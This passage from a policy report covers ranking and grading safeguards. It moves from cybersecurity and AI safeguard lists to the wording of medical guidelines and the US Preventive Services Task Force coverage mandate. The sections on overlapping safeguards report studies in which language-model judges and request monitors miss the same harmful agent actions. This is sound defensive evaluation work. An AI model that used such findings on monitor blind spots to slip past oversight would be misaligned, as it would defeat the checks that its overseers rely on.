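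Even a well-prioritised list may not suit every organisation. CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* describes how a cybersecurity research centre at Indiana University built an assessment programme for the state's local governments. The centre considered the CIS list well prioritised but decided it couldn't adopt any existing standard in full.

None of these rankings comes from a systematic review of studies. Woods and Seymour (2023) point out in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* that no authority collects the evidence and ranks security measures by how well they work. In their own review of the studies, attack surface management (reducing what an attacker can reach) consistently came first, and patch cadence (how quickly an organisation installs updates) came second.

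The Australian ratings match the research on updates. They are harder to compare on reducing attack surface, because the directorate splits that work across several entries. For example, it rates disabling unneeded features as "essential" in web browsers and office software but "very good" in the operating system. The research could be confounded too, since companies that install updates quickly may also have better staff and bigger budgets.

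### The case for and against ranking

The main argument for ranking safeguards is that nobody can implement all of them. If a safety lead spent two days considering each of the 831 safeguards on the MIT team's list, it would take more than seven years of working days, and by then most of the models would be obsolete. An organisation without a ranking will make its own, perhaps by choosing whatever is cheapest or easiest to show an auditor. Other people can at least criticise and correct a published ranking.

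One objection to numbered lists is that they imply false precision, because they don't show whether first and second place are almost tied or far apart. Broad categories avoid this, but a small change in the evidence can move a safeguard near a cut-off into a different category. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, the lowest agreement on filters for any harm was 51%, so filters would have missed a 50% cut-off if a couple of experts had answered differently.

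Another objection is that organisations may neglect whatever ranks low. A company might adopt the top ten safeguards and stop, even if the eleventh is the only one that deals with its biggest danger. Attackers can also read a published ranking and look for weaknesses that most companies leave until last. The Australian Signals Directorate partly deals with this by telling organisations to keep working down the list until the remaining risk is acceptable.

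The most serious difficulty is that a safeguard's rank depends on context. The same output filter can rank high for a hosted model and low for a downloadable one. A panel could make several rankings, as the directorate did for different threats, but ranking safeguards separately for each of MIT's 24 risks and for both types of model would take 48 lists. A panel would do better to start with the few combinations of risk and model type that matter most.

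### Safeguards that overlap

A ranking can mislead even when it covers only one threat and one type of company, because a safeguard's value depends on what is already in place. Suppose a company has a filter that misses 10% of dangerous requests and considers adding another that also misses 10%. If their failures are independent, only 1% of dangerous requests get past both, but if they miss the same requests, 10% still get through and the second filter is a waste of money.

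Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between. If the filters miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same set of requests, the share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. For two filters that each miss 10%, this comes to 1% + 9% × ρ. A correlation of 0.5 therefore lets 5.5% through. A cruder filter that misses 30% of requests, but does so independently of the first, would let only 3% through. The company should buy the cruder one, although it would rank lower on any list that scored filters one at a time.

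People who recommend layers of safeguards usually assume that the layers fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven layers and found that more attacks got through than tests of each layer alone predicted, in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. The stack also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap between safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it takes them. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. Some safeguards were language models acting as judges, and one was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text.

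| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The rules performed worse than a judge on their own, but adding them to a judge helped much more than adding a second judge. An extra pack of rules cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth but didn't improve the stack, because its judges would have caught all the additional actions anyway. A crude blocklist missed 86% of the actions by itself, yet it caught a few that three judges had all missed.

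These results may not hold elsewhere, because the developers had already revised the rules using some of the test cases, and no attacker was trying to get around the rules. On cases from another source, the rules missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked, and their misses overlapped considerably more with the judges' misses.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, also found substantial overlap among seven monitors that screen requests to a model. Of the 21 possible pairs, 15 missed the same requests more often than independent monitors would. When Karne allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless requests, all seven monitors together let through 184 of 344 harmful requests that the model would sometimes answer, while the best monitor alone let through 153. Every monitor adds false alarms, so keeping the total at 1% meant making each one less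 sensitive.

A company could deal with overlap between safeguards by choosing them one at a time. It would start with the best one, test the others alongside it, add whichever stops the most remaining harm for its cost, and repeat. This takes more testing than a fixed ranking, but the tests on agents and filters are cheap enough to run often. Asking experts about combinations is a rougher substitute. When Uuk and colleagues asked them, a ban on high-stakes uses of AI ranked higher than it had on its own, and access for outside researchers ranked lower. They warn that some of these shifts may just reflect inconsistent answers to a long survey.

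The Australian Signals Directorate allows for overlap between safeguards but does not measure it. It groups safeguards by whether they keep attackers out, limit the damage, detect an intrusion or restore lost data. For outside attackers, it suggests starting with safeguards rated "essential" from several of these groups, then moving on to those rated "excellent". It also recommends using one vendor's antivirus software on email gateways and another's on individual computers, since a second copy of the same product would probably miss the same malware.

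## How readers understand grades

The Australian Signals Directorate stopped numbering its safeguards because some readers misinterpreted the numbers. Readers can misinterpret letters and words too. A panel may weigh the evidence well and still mislead people by expressing its judgment in a phrase such as "we suggest" or "likely". Experiments have tested how doctors, patients and the general public interpret such wording, but have not tested the engineers, executives and regulators who would read a graded AI framework.

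### Words for strong and weak advice

*“Might” or “suggest”?* reports a randomised trial among medical residents (doctors in specialist training) in Canada and the United States, in which 341 of 441 residents responded. Each resident read one strong and one weak recommendation in one of three styles: "we recommend" and "we suggest", "clinicians should" and "clinicians might", or "we recommend" and "we conditionally recommend". The residents then chose what they would do in an imaginary case, and the researchers judged whether the choice suited the strength of the recommendation.

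No style of wording was clearly better than the others. The best one depended on whether the advice was strong or weak and whether it was for or against a treatment. Most residents responded to the strong recommendations by choosing an action suited to weak ones. The researchers concluded that guideline writers need to state which strength each phrase stands for.

Readers interpret "must" more consistently than weaker terms. In an online survey, 445 registrants for a US health research agency's 2008 conference read recommendations containing 12 different terms. They rated how much obligation they thought the guideline's writers intended by each term, from 0 (none) to 100 (full). "Must" had a median of 100, and the middle half of the answers spanned only 5 points. "May" had a median of 37 and "may consider" 33. The other terms fell in between, with wide and overlapping ranges. More than half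 of the respondents had helped write guidelines, so inexperience alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

*Evidence-informed language* (Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) notes that guideline writers usually avoid "must" because it can suggest a legal duty that doesn't exist. That leaves them with the words that people interpret less consistently.

The rest of a recommendation's wording may matter more than its verb. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites a study by Grol and colleagues in which Dutch general practitioners followed clear recommendations 67% of the time and vague ones 35% of the time. A typical vague recommendation tells doctors to offer a treatment "if clinically appropriate" without specifying when that is. Some of the difference may be because clear recommendations tend to concern simpler tasks. But in an experiment that used descriptions of patients with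 back pain, people who read specific guidelines also ordered nerve and muscle tests more appropriately than people who read vague ones. The request for "appropriate" safeguards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the same weakness.

### What doctors do with a weak recommendation

Griebenow and colleagues surveyed 1,081 physicians and 539 medical students in German-speaking countries in 2021 and 2022. They presented GRADE's four kinds of recommendation in a fixed order, without naming a disease or a drug, and asked participants what they would do and how many of 100 eligible patients they would treat.

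| Recommendation | Most definite response | Average number treated per 100 | Couldn't give a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, for | 87.3% would treat everyone | 88 | 15.9% |
| Weak, for | 8.6% would treat everyone | 46 | 25.6% |
| Weak, against | 40.4% would treat no one | 19 | 26.3% |
| Strong, against | 88.6% would treat no one | 7 | 16.4% |

The German-speaking participants understood the strong recommendations fairly well. They went through all four categories, which makes the differences between the categories easier to see. The trial with residents seems to contradict this finding, but those residents saw only one strong and one weak recommendation and had to infer the strength from the verb.

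Participants responded differently to the weak recommendation in favour. Of these, 47.2% would treat selected patients and 44.1% would only consider treatment. The large majority of physicians gave a number between 30 and 80 patients out of 100.

GRADE's developers want some variation, since patients' values differ. But if values were the only reason for it, doctors with similar patients would treat similar numbers of them. A range of 30 to 80 suggests that a patient's treatment would depend a good deal on which doctor they saw. The average of 46 is also too low for a treatment that most informed patients are supposed to want.

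Griebenow and colleagues found that phrases such as "selected patients" didn't help, because participants who chose them gave widely overlapping numbers. They suggest describing the kind of patient who is likely to benefit. A panel on AI safeguards could likewise write "for companies that run a model on their own servers" instead of "where appropriate".

The survey also tested words for the evidence itself. Participants ranked three statements by strength: a drug "causes" improved life expectancy, "is associated with" improved life expectancy, or "could" improve life expectancy. Editors of heart journals had proposed "associated with" to signal that a finding comes from a study without random assignment, and a German doctors' union had proposed "could" for the same purpose.

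Only 48.5% of participants ranked "associated with" as weaker than "causes", as the editors intended. Another 42% considered the two equally strong, and 7% thought "associated with" was stronger. Far more participants, 87.3%, read "could" as intended. Neither years of study nor years of practice made a difference.

The survey mildly supports GRADE's use of "may improve" when certainty is low, because readers will probably notice that "may" is weaker than a plain "improves". It doesn't show whether they can tell "may" from "likely", or whether the result holds in English. "May" also has two meanings. "Filters may reduce attacks" describes the evidence, while "developers may use filters" gives permission, and readers could confuse the two in a framework that contains both sentences.

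### Evidence with and without advice

Some critics of guidelines think that panels should summarise weak evidence and let readers draw their own conclusions. Neumann, Alonso-Coello and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do clinicians want recommendations?*, a randomised trial with 496 clinicians at medical meetings in 10 countries. Each clinician considered two questions on which the evidence had low or very low certainty. For one question they got a GRADE table of the evidence and the panel's recommendation, and for the other the evidence alone.

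The clinicians then answered four multiple-choice questions about the risk without treatment, the difference treatment made, its confidence interval and the certainty of the evidence. The table shows how many got all four right.

| Clinical question | With recommendation | Evidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Oseltamivir for avian flu | 39% | 39% |
| Aspirin for people prone to blood clots but without symptoms | 25% | 32% |
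| More potassium in the diet | 40% | 43% |
| Compression stockings for long-distance travellers | 44% | 57% |

In seven of the eight groups, fewer than half of the clinicians understood the whole summary. Seeing a recommendation didn't improve their understanding, and on stockings the clinicians who saw one did worse. The recommendation may not be the reason, because Neumann and colleagues also gave the evidence-only groups a prose version of the table, so those clinicians read the same evidence twice.

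Recommendations affected what clinicians planned to do. For avian flu, 79% would give oseltamivir after reading the panel's strong recommendation, compared with 54% of those who saw only the evidence. For aspirin, which the panel strongly recommended against, 91% would withhold it with the recommendation and 85% without. The aspirin result is less certain because the 95% interval for that difference of 6 percentage points runs from about −2 to 14, although Neumann and colleagues found a significant difference on a four-point scale from "yes" to "no".

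In both groups, about 84% thought that oseltamivir's benefits outweighed its harms, but many of those who saw only the evidence made this judgment and still wouldn't prescribe the drug. An engineer might likewise agree that a filter does more good than harm but leave it out because nobody recommended installing it.

Neumann and colleagues call the choices that matched the panel's advice "more appropriate", which assumes that the panel was right. Several of these researchers belong to the GRADE working group, and the oseltamivir recommendation was strong despite very low certainty evidence. The trial shows that a recommendation influences people who don't fully understand the evidence, and a mistaken one would presumably influence them too. It is therefore more important that panels are disciplined about discordant recommendations such as this one, because most readers won't catch a panel's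 error by checking the table.

Most of the clinicians preferred having recommendations alongside the evidence, 86% when the recommendations were strong and 81% when they were weak.

### Letters, numbers and symbols

In *Symbols were superior to numbers for presenting strength of recommendations* (2007), Akl, Maroun and colleagues randomly assigned grade formats to 84 people at a community health education programme and tested what they understood. For strength of recommendation, 74% understood the symbols and 14% understood the numbers. For quality of evidence, almost as many understood symbols (91%) as letters (95%), but participants rated the letters easier to understand.

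Participants probably did poorly with numbers partly because a bare "1" or "2" doesn't show which end of the scale is better, whereas most people know from school that an A is better than a C. The trial was small, and participants' preferences were less lopsided than their scores, with only about half preferring the symbols to the numbers.

Codes that combine letters and numbers can confuse even doctors. *The development of a guideline implementability tool (GUIDE-IT)* describes family physicians who struggled with draft recommendations partly because they didn't know what "Grade A, level 1" meant. They also found the drafts wordy and disorganised.

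People may trust a grade without knowing how to use it. In *Attitudes and Perceptions about Clinical Guidelines*, which reports interviews and discussions with Spanish physicians, participants saw tables of evidence levels as a sign of rigour and transparency. One considered a guideline more reliable if it showed a level of evidence for each recommendation. Yet the researchers noted that physicians didn't necessarily know how to use the levels, which takes some knowledge of research methods. A company could exploit this by adding grades to its safety framework, which would make the framework look more scientific whether or not anyone had reviewed the evidence properly.

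### Probability words in climate reports

The largest experiments on wording concern the IPCC's climate reports, which use seven standard phrases for likelihood. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 people at the University of Illinois 13 sentences, most of them from an IPCC report and a few adapted. For each sentence, participants gave their best estimate of the probability it was meant to convey, and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the words. A second could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third saw the IPCC's numerical range beside each probability phrase, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

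When the sentence gave no numbers, people interpreted the phrases as closer to 50% than intended. A quarter of them put "very likely" below 70%. The median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the intended maximum.

The table of definitions helped only a little. Excluding the phrase "more likely than not", 13.5% of the ranges people gave with the table fell entirely within the IPCC's definitions, compared with 6.1% without it. Printing numbers in the sentence worked better. It cut the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41% and lowered the median for "very unlikely" to 17%. Even so, half of the people who saw numbers ranked at least one pair of phrases in the wrong order.

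Budescu and other colleagues later repeated the comparison with about 11,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Verma, Howgego and Padma of the news site SciDev.Net report that participants who saw only words in the sentence interpreted them correctly 27% of the time, compared with 40% for those who also saw numbers. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%, and that adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme phrases.

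A result of 40% is still poor for people who had the answer in front of them. Budescu told Verma and colleagues that some participants may have let their own views about the climate influence their estimates, although they were asked only what the authors meant. Similarly, someone who thinks talk of AI catastrophe is science fiction may read "10 to 20%" and answer 5%.

Another remedy is to change the definitions to fit the way people already use the words. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes cut-offs that his team derived from Americans' everyday usage and then tested on Australian and British answers. About 40% of the answers fitted the new cut-offs, compared with 26% for the official ones. Part of this gain is automatic, because a wider range for "very likely" includes more answers. Reports would also lose their usual term for a probability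 above 90%.

N. H. Ravindranath, who helped to draft an IPCC summary for policymakers, saw no reason to change the descriptions. He told Verma and colleagues that policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and that none had raised a serious objection. The lack of objections is weak evidence of understanding. Budescu and colleagues describe an "illusion of communication", in which people assume that everybody uses words for probability the way they do. A minister who takes "very likely" to mean 70% has no reason to object, because she doesn't know she has misread it.

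Experts can also differ in how well they know what grades mean. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed IPCC authors and found that physical scientists knew the panel's guidance on these terms better than authors from other fields did. An AI panel that includes engineers, lawyers and economists should expect the same problem among its members.

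These results matter most for ratings of urgency. In the worked example of an AI accident, a panel should adopt the unproven safeguard if the yearly risk is 2% but not if it is 0.2%. On the IPCC's scale, 2% is "very unlikely" and 0.2% is "exceptionally unlikely". Readers who take "very unlikely" to mean 33% will probably not infer a tenfold difference from the two phrases, so the panel needs to print the numbers.

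### What the US public knew

Lantz, Evans and colleagues (2016) report in *Knowledge of and Attitudes Toward Evidence-Based Guidelines* that only 7.7% of a nationally representative sample of 2,529 US adults had heard of the USPSTF in late 2013. About a third (32.6%) trusted a government task force to make fair guidelines, and 38.2% believed that the government uses guidelines to ration health care.

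Low name recognition isn't a serious failure in itself, because the Task Force writes for clinicians. Distrust is a bigger problem, because patients have to act on the advice. People liked guidelines in general, and *National Survey Demonstrates Low Consumer Knowledge and Mistrust of Prevention Guidelines* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2016) reports that 53.4% thought it important for providers to follow them. But when Lantz and colleagues described patients who asked for a cancer test and whose doctors advised against it on the basis of a guideline, fewer than 10% of respondents thought the doctor's recommendation was enough to settle the matter without more discussion or the patient's own research.

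That may be a reasonable wish to take part in the decision rather than a rejection of the evidence. Either way, a panel on AI safeguards shouldn't expect a grade to reassure the public if hardly anyone has heard of the body that issued it.

### Engineers, executives and regulators

People interpret probability words differently and read them as closer to 50% than intended. This finding is the most likely to carry over to AI, because it appeared in every sample in the 24-country study and doesn't depend on climate science. Technical training may not prevent it. About half of physicians didn't read "associated with" as the journal editors intended, even though physicians learn about study design.

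Weak recommendations will probably cause at least as much trouble in AI as in medicine. Readers can't tell from the word "conditional" what the condition is, and a company has a reason to choose the cheapest reading. An executive who has to pay for a safeguard has money at stake, unlike the residents who treated strong advice as weak.

Engineers may understand the verbs in recommendations better than doctors do. International technical standards bodies have rules on when to write "shall", "should" or "can", so an engineer who works with standards has probably learned that "shall" is a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Even in standards, KANBrief (2015), a German newsletter on safety standards, warns that a careless choice of verb creates unintended room for interpretation. Executives may never have seen these rules, so one might take "should" as an order and another as a polite suggestion.

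The result on symbols and numbers is the least likely to hold. It comes from 84 members of the public. Security engineers may be used to numbered priorities, such as the P1 to P3 codes that NIST once attached to its safeguards, and so may find a "1" clear.

It's also hard to predict how much a recommendation would change what a company does. A doctor often decides alone and quickly, whereas a company may take weeks and involve lawyers, finance staff and the safety team. The closest evidence is a study of World Health Organization guidelines, cited by Neumann and colleagues, in which governments adopted both strong and weak recommendations into national policy at relatively high rates. Regulators may therefore turn weak recommendations into policy more readily than their authors expect.

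A test on these readers could follow Neumann and colleagues' design. Researchers would invent several safeguards, so that nobody could answer from memory, and describe a company that has to choose among them. Each participant would see some safeguards with a single letter grade and others with strength and certainty stated separately, in random order. They would say which safeguard has the better evidence, which one a new study might change their mind about, and how they would divide a fixed budget.

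The scenarios should include a strong recommendation with very low certainty evidence, to test whether readers assume the safeguard is proven to work, and a safeguard with insufficient evidence, to test whether they conclude that it doesn't work. Some recommendations should be wrong for the company described, such as an output filter for a model that anyone can download. Researchers could then measure whether readers notice, instead of always counting following the panel as the right answer.

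The sample need not be huge. Suppose that 60% of engineers would choose correctly with one format and 75% with the other. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each format needs about

7.85 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 150

answers. If every engineer sees both formats, 150 engineers are enough, and the same number of executives and regulators would bring the total to 450, slightly fewer than Neumann and colleagues recruited. Executives would be the hardest to find, and researchers shouldn't fill the gap with students, because the point is to learn how people with a budget to protect read the advice.

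Griebenow and colleagues want guideline writers to test wording before they adopt it. The six companies in the White House accord could test their minimum standards by giving a draft to a few dozen of their own engineers and asking which safeguards it requires. This would catch the worst ambiguities in an afternoon. Survey answers only approximate what people do, though, so researchers would also need to check a year later which safeguards the companies had installed.

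## What happens when payment or legal duty depends on a grade

Patients, insurers and drug companies can gain or lose a great deal from a grade, unlike the people in those experiments, who lost nothing by misreading one. Since 2010, US law has required most private health plans to pay the full cost of services that the USPSTF grades A or B. The rule covers more than 150 million people, including 37 million children, according to the 2022 government figures in AlterNet's *'Unclear' if task force behind cancer screening, heart disease recs will meet under Trump*.

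### How a grade became a payment rule

From 1984 to 2010 the Task Force only gave advice, which insurers could ignore. Then Congress passed the Affordable Care Act, which stops most insurers from charging patients for services graded A or B. Congress tied coverage to the Task Force's current grades rather than to a fixed list, so the services covered change as the panel votes (Supreme Court, *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.*, 2025). Insurers have at least a year after a new grade before they must pay. More than 40 services have an A or B, including statins for people at risk of heart disease, nicotine patches, and physical therapy that helps older people avoid falls.

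Under this arrangement, Congress doesn't have to debate every new test, and coverage can keep up with research. But the Task Force drew the line between grades B and C to guide doctors, and Congress later used it to decide what patients get for free.

| Grade | Advice to clinicians | What the grade requires of most private insurers |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Offer the service | Cover it without charge |
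| C | Offer it to selected patients | Nothing |
| D | Discourage it | Nothing |
| I | None for or against | Nothing |

Bibbins-Domingo testified as the panel's chair that grades A, B and C all favour a service and differ only in how much benefit to expect (*Testimony for the House Energy and Commerce Health Subcommittee Hearing*, 2016). Under the payment rule, however, a C has the same effect as a D.

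The line also depends on judgment. The Task Force has no numerical cut-off between a moderate and a small net benefit, and a grade needs the votes of two-thirds of its members, or 11 of 16. If ten members consider a scan's net benefit moderate and six consider it small, the B grade fails by one vote. The lower grade makes little difference to a doctor, who may still offer the scan to many of the same patients, but a patient with a high deductible might have to pay the whole price.

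Former Task Force member Maureen Phipps told a meeting of obstetricians in 2018 that the Task Force had never asked for this role, according to AJMC's *USPSTF Session Brings Lively Comments on Link Between Ratings, Coverage*.

### Mammograms

The first serious conflict came before the payment rule became law. In November 2009, while Congress was debating the Act, the Task Force stopped recommending routine mammograms for women in their 40s and was heavily criticized. Congress kept the link between grades and coverage, but for mammography it required the health department to use the Task Force's 2002 advice, which was to screen women every one or two years from the age of 40.

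The exception didn't end the dispute. When the Task Force later drafted a new C grade for screening mammography in women aged 40 to 49, the consultancy Avalere calculated that 17 million of them could lose guaranteed coverage (*Updated Breast Cancer Screening Recommendation Could Eliminate Guaranteed Coverage of Mammography for 17M Women*).

At the 2018 meeting, obstetricians complained that some women in their 40s couldn't get coverage for mammograms the doctors thought they needed. One said that other organisations were using the guidelines "in a way to save money for corporations". Phipps replied that the Task Force discusses subgroups in its full statements, and that another federal agency supported screening women in their 40s. The obstetricians answered that patients, and sometimes payers, read only the headlines.

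These anecdotes come from one room and are hard to reconcile with the exception Congress had made. Some plans may have been exempt from the mandate, or their staff may have looked only at the letter grade. The Task Force raised the grade to a B in 2024, which settled the matter for now for women in their 40s.

One health system's records give some idea of how much advice and payment each affect what patients do. *Mammography Screening in a Large Health System Following the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force Recommendations and the Affordable Care Act* compares the number of mammograms per month before and after the recommendations, and before and after the Act.

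| Age | Mammograms per month at the start | Change after the new advice | Change after the coverage law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 948 | −106 (−11.2%) | +57 (+6.0%)* |
| 50–74 | 2,587 | +8 (+0.3%)* | +184 (+7.2%) |
| 75 and over | 549 | −55 (−10.0%) | −7 (−1.2%)* |
| All ages | 4,147 | −139 (−3.3%)* | +233 (+5.6%) |

*Not statistically significant.

The advice seems to have had the expected effect. Screening fell among women in their 40s and women over 74, but hardly changed in the age group for which the Task Force still recommended it. Screening in that group rose after the coverage law.

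It's less clear whether free mammograms caused the rise. Among women with commercial insurance, the increase was only about 32 mammograms a month, with a 95% interval from about −71 to 134. Most of the extra mammograms therefore went to other women, such as those on Medicare, the public programme for older Americans, which the Act also changed. The study had no comparison group of women whose coverage stayed the same, so a GRADE reviewer would probably have low certainty at best that the law increased screening.

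### Prostate tests

In 2012 the Task Force gave a D to prostate cancer screening with the PSA blood test, because screening helped some men but harmed many more. The full statement was more flexible than the grade, since the Task Force accepted that some men would still ask for the test and told doctors to make sure these men understood the possible benefits and harms before choosing.

The Task Force also called for more research on men at high risk. African American men are 1.6 times as likely as white men to get prostate cancer, but they made up less than 4% of the men in the US trials that the Task Force reviewed. A doctor can take this into account when advising a patient, but the payment rule depends only on the letter grade, so a man at high risk had no more guarantee of coverage than anyone else. The Task Force could give separate grades for different groups, but only if the trials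 include enough people from each.

Testifying on a bill to change how the Task Force worked, Bibbins-Domingo defended its practice of consulting specialists without giving them a vote. For its update on prostate cancer screening, it had consulted 15 experts on the disease, including three urologists. She argued that the guidelines often affect specialists' livelihoods, and that many specialists have ties to companies that make screening tests or treatments.

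### Lobbying and the price of a free service

Manufacturers have an interest in the grades too. In 2016 the drug company Mylan was lobbying to have its EpiPen, an injector that stops dangerous allergic reactions, classified as a preventive service. According to GBH's *rethinking automatic insurance coverage for preventive health care* (2016), Mylan had raised the price more than fivefold since 2007, and a pack of two cost over $633.

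Suppose a patient's plan makes her pay 20% of the price of an EpiPen pack. She pays about $127, and if Mylan doubles the price she pays about $253, which may lead her to complain or look for an alternative. If the EpiPen had a B grade, she would pay nothing either way. Her insurer would pay the whole $633 increase and recover it through everyone's premiums, so Mylan would have less reason to hold the price down.

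Virginia Moyer, a former chair of the Task Force, said the EpiPen "just plain is not a preventive service", because the people who carry it already have a diagnosed allergy. She and two other former leaders, Michael LeFevre and Ned Calonge, proposed that the Task Force "inform, but not determine" coverage. Besides lobbying, they worried that if insurers pay for free preventive care by raising deductibles, sick patients might find it harder to afford equally important treatment. Joe Antos, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, cautioned against blaming preventive care alone for rising deductibles.

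AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) explains that the Task Force has a long-standing policy of keeping cost out of its grades because an A or B triggers coverage. This spares its members from deciding which care is too expensive, but a service can then become free for millions of people without anyone having to consider whether it is worth the price.

Bibbins-Domingo, who chaired the Task Force when her three predecessors made their proposal, viewed the mandate more favorably than they did. She agreed that evidence of effectiveness is only one factor in deciding coverage, but she considered the A and B services a "logical minimum standard" and noted that insurers may cover more. Which view is better depends largely on what insurers would cover if the law left the choice to them.

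### What insurers do when they can choose

In *Drug coverage policies and clinical guidelines alignment*, Rucker, Beinfeld and colleagues (2025) examined 5,699 coverage policies from 18 large commercial health plans, covering 389 pairings of a specialty drug with a non-cancer condition. Plans often restrict such drugs, for example by making patients try another drug first or show that their disease is severe enough. The researchers checked whether US guidelines advised similar restrictions, using the drug's official label as the reference point.

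Plans' decisions agreed with guidelines 67% of the time when the guidelines advised restrictions, but only 37% of the time when they did not. If the remaining 63% of those decisions all added restrictions, then plans restricted drugs almost as often without a guideline's support as with it. This comparison is rough, because plans imposed restrictions in 61% of all decisions, and the overall rate should fall between 63% and 67% if the categories matched exactly. Still, something other than the guidelines seems to drive most restrictions, and price is the obvious candidate.

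The results don't distinguish strong recommendations from conditional ones. When a panel conditionally recommends a treatment, it still expects most informed patients to want it, so an insurer that refused to pay because the panel wasn't sure would be misreading the recommendation. It would be fairer to pay whenever the doctor and patient had discussed the choice.

Insurers don't use every unfavourable grade to save money. Managed Care's *In Early Diagnosis, Too, We Find That Less Is More* describes eight screenings that the Task Force had discouraged since 2011. Most were popular with patients, which made it harder for health plans to drop them. "All payers are struggling with these new recommendations," said Robert McDonough, who headed clinical policy at the insurer Aetna.

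If grades informed coverage decisions but didn't determine them, some insurers would therefore probably start charging for services that are free today. The harm to patients might be smaller than the study of specialty drugs suggests, because those drugs are expensive and many preventive services are cheap. The former chairs' proposal would reduce the pressure on the Task Force, but patients would bear some of the cost. Congress could limit that cost by having a separate body decide on coverage after considering both the grade and the price.

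### Kennedy v. Braidwood

Employers who objected to paying for certain services also had a reason to challenge the Task Force. Braidwood Management, a Texas health and wellness centre with about 70 employees, wanted to exclude some drugs from its health plan and charge copayments for others. The health secretary appoints Task Force members. Braidwood, several individuals and other small businesses argued that the members held so much power that the Constitution required the President to nominate them and the Senate to confirm them.

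The argument would have had little force before 2010, when the panel's recommendations were purely advisory. Congress also made the case harder to defend by requiring, in the same Act that gave the grades legal force, that members and their recommendations be "independent and, to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure". A federal appeals court concluded that members with that much independence couldn't also be working under a political appointee's supervision, so their appointments were unconstitutional.

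To save the mandate, the government therefore had to show that the Task Force was under political control. In June 2025 the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three. It gave two main reasons:

- The secretary can remove members at any time, without giving a cause.
- The secretary can review an A or B during the interval of at least a year and stop it from taking effect.

The majority thought "independent" was best read as free from undue influence by members' outside affiliations, such as universities, hospitals and professional associations. It said that even if the word also gave members some protection from the secretary, that protection would apply only while they were writing a recommendation.

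The secretary can block an A or B grade, but he can't order the Task Force to give one. He can, however, appoint members who are likely to vote the way he wants, and existing members know that he can dismiss them.

The ruling preserved patients' free services and made the secretary's control over the panel much harder to dispute. Campos-Outcalt (2025) writes in *US Preventive Services Task Force* that it further politicised the panel, and points out that nothing requires the panel to keep using its trusted methods for judging evidence. Because the coverage mandate remains, insurers could have to pay for whatever a future panel graded A or B, even if it had abandoned those methods. The ruling didn't create all of the secretary's powers, since the lower courts had already accepted that the secretary could dismiss members at will.

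### The Task Force in late 2026

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. soon used his authority when his department cancelled the Task Force's July 2025 meeting three days before it was due to start. A government shutdown prevented the November meeting, and officials postponed the one planned for March 2026. Members kept meeting online most weeks, but they couldn't approve recommendations without a formal meeting. They issued five new recommendations in 2025, compared with 20 or more in a typical year, and none in early 2026, according to AcademyHealth's *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force at a Crossroads*.

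Kennedy told senators that the Task Force was "lackadaisical and negligent", Scientific American reported. In May 2026 he dismissed its leaders, John Wong and Esa Davis. In his letters to them, he praised their work and encouraged them to reapply, but gave no clear reason for removing them (OPB, *RFK Jr. fires leaders of group that sets guidelines for preventive health screenings*, 2026). In September he added eight members, including a cardiovascular expert, a radiologist, a gastroenterologist and a specialist in health finance (Reuters, *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health committee*, 2026).

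The eight newcomers are half of the panel. Approving a grade takes 11 votes, so they can't do it on their own, but any six members can block one. If a vote is blocked or delayed, the mandate stays in force and insurers keep paying according to the old grades, however outdated those become.

The Task Force met on 19 and 20 November 2026, its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025. AcademyHealth, an association of health services researchers, thought the members asked the right questions, including whether a service does more good than harm for people without symptoms. More worryingly, it reported that some members said the health department had edited their recommendation on cervical cancer screening, including by removing references to race and ethnicity. When they asked whether the text could go back for public comment, they were told the changes were merely editorial.

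On the second day, three outside experts chosen by government staff spent two hours arguing for more screening. All three had disclosed advisory roles with drug companies, and nobody presented a systematic review alongside their talks. The department said the presentations did not influence the Task Force's topics or decisions.

All 16 members now serve under conflict-of-interest waivers, whereas candidates previously had to sell investments that posed a conflict. Three new members had to sit out the discussion of cervical cancer screening. They were among those who received waivers despite owning stock in large drug and biotech companies, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Kennedy & crew’s chaos, conflicts of interest, mixed messages* (Schwitzer, 2026). Bibbins-Domingo cited much the same conflicts in 2016 as a reason not to let specialists vote.

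Members also proposed a working group on cost-effectiveness, which could help whoever decides on coverage. But if cost became part of the grade while the mandate stayed in place, a service could drop from a B to a C because it was expensive, and doctors would no longer know whether a C meant a small benefit or a high price.

### Legal duties for AI safeguards

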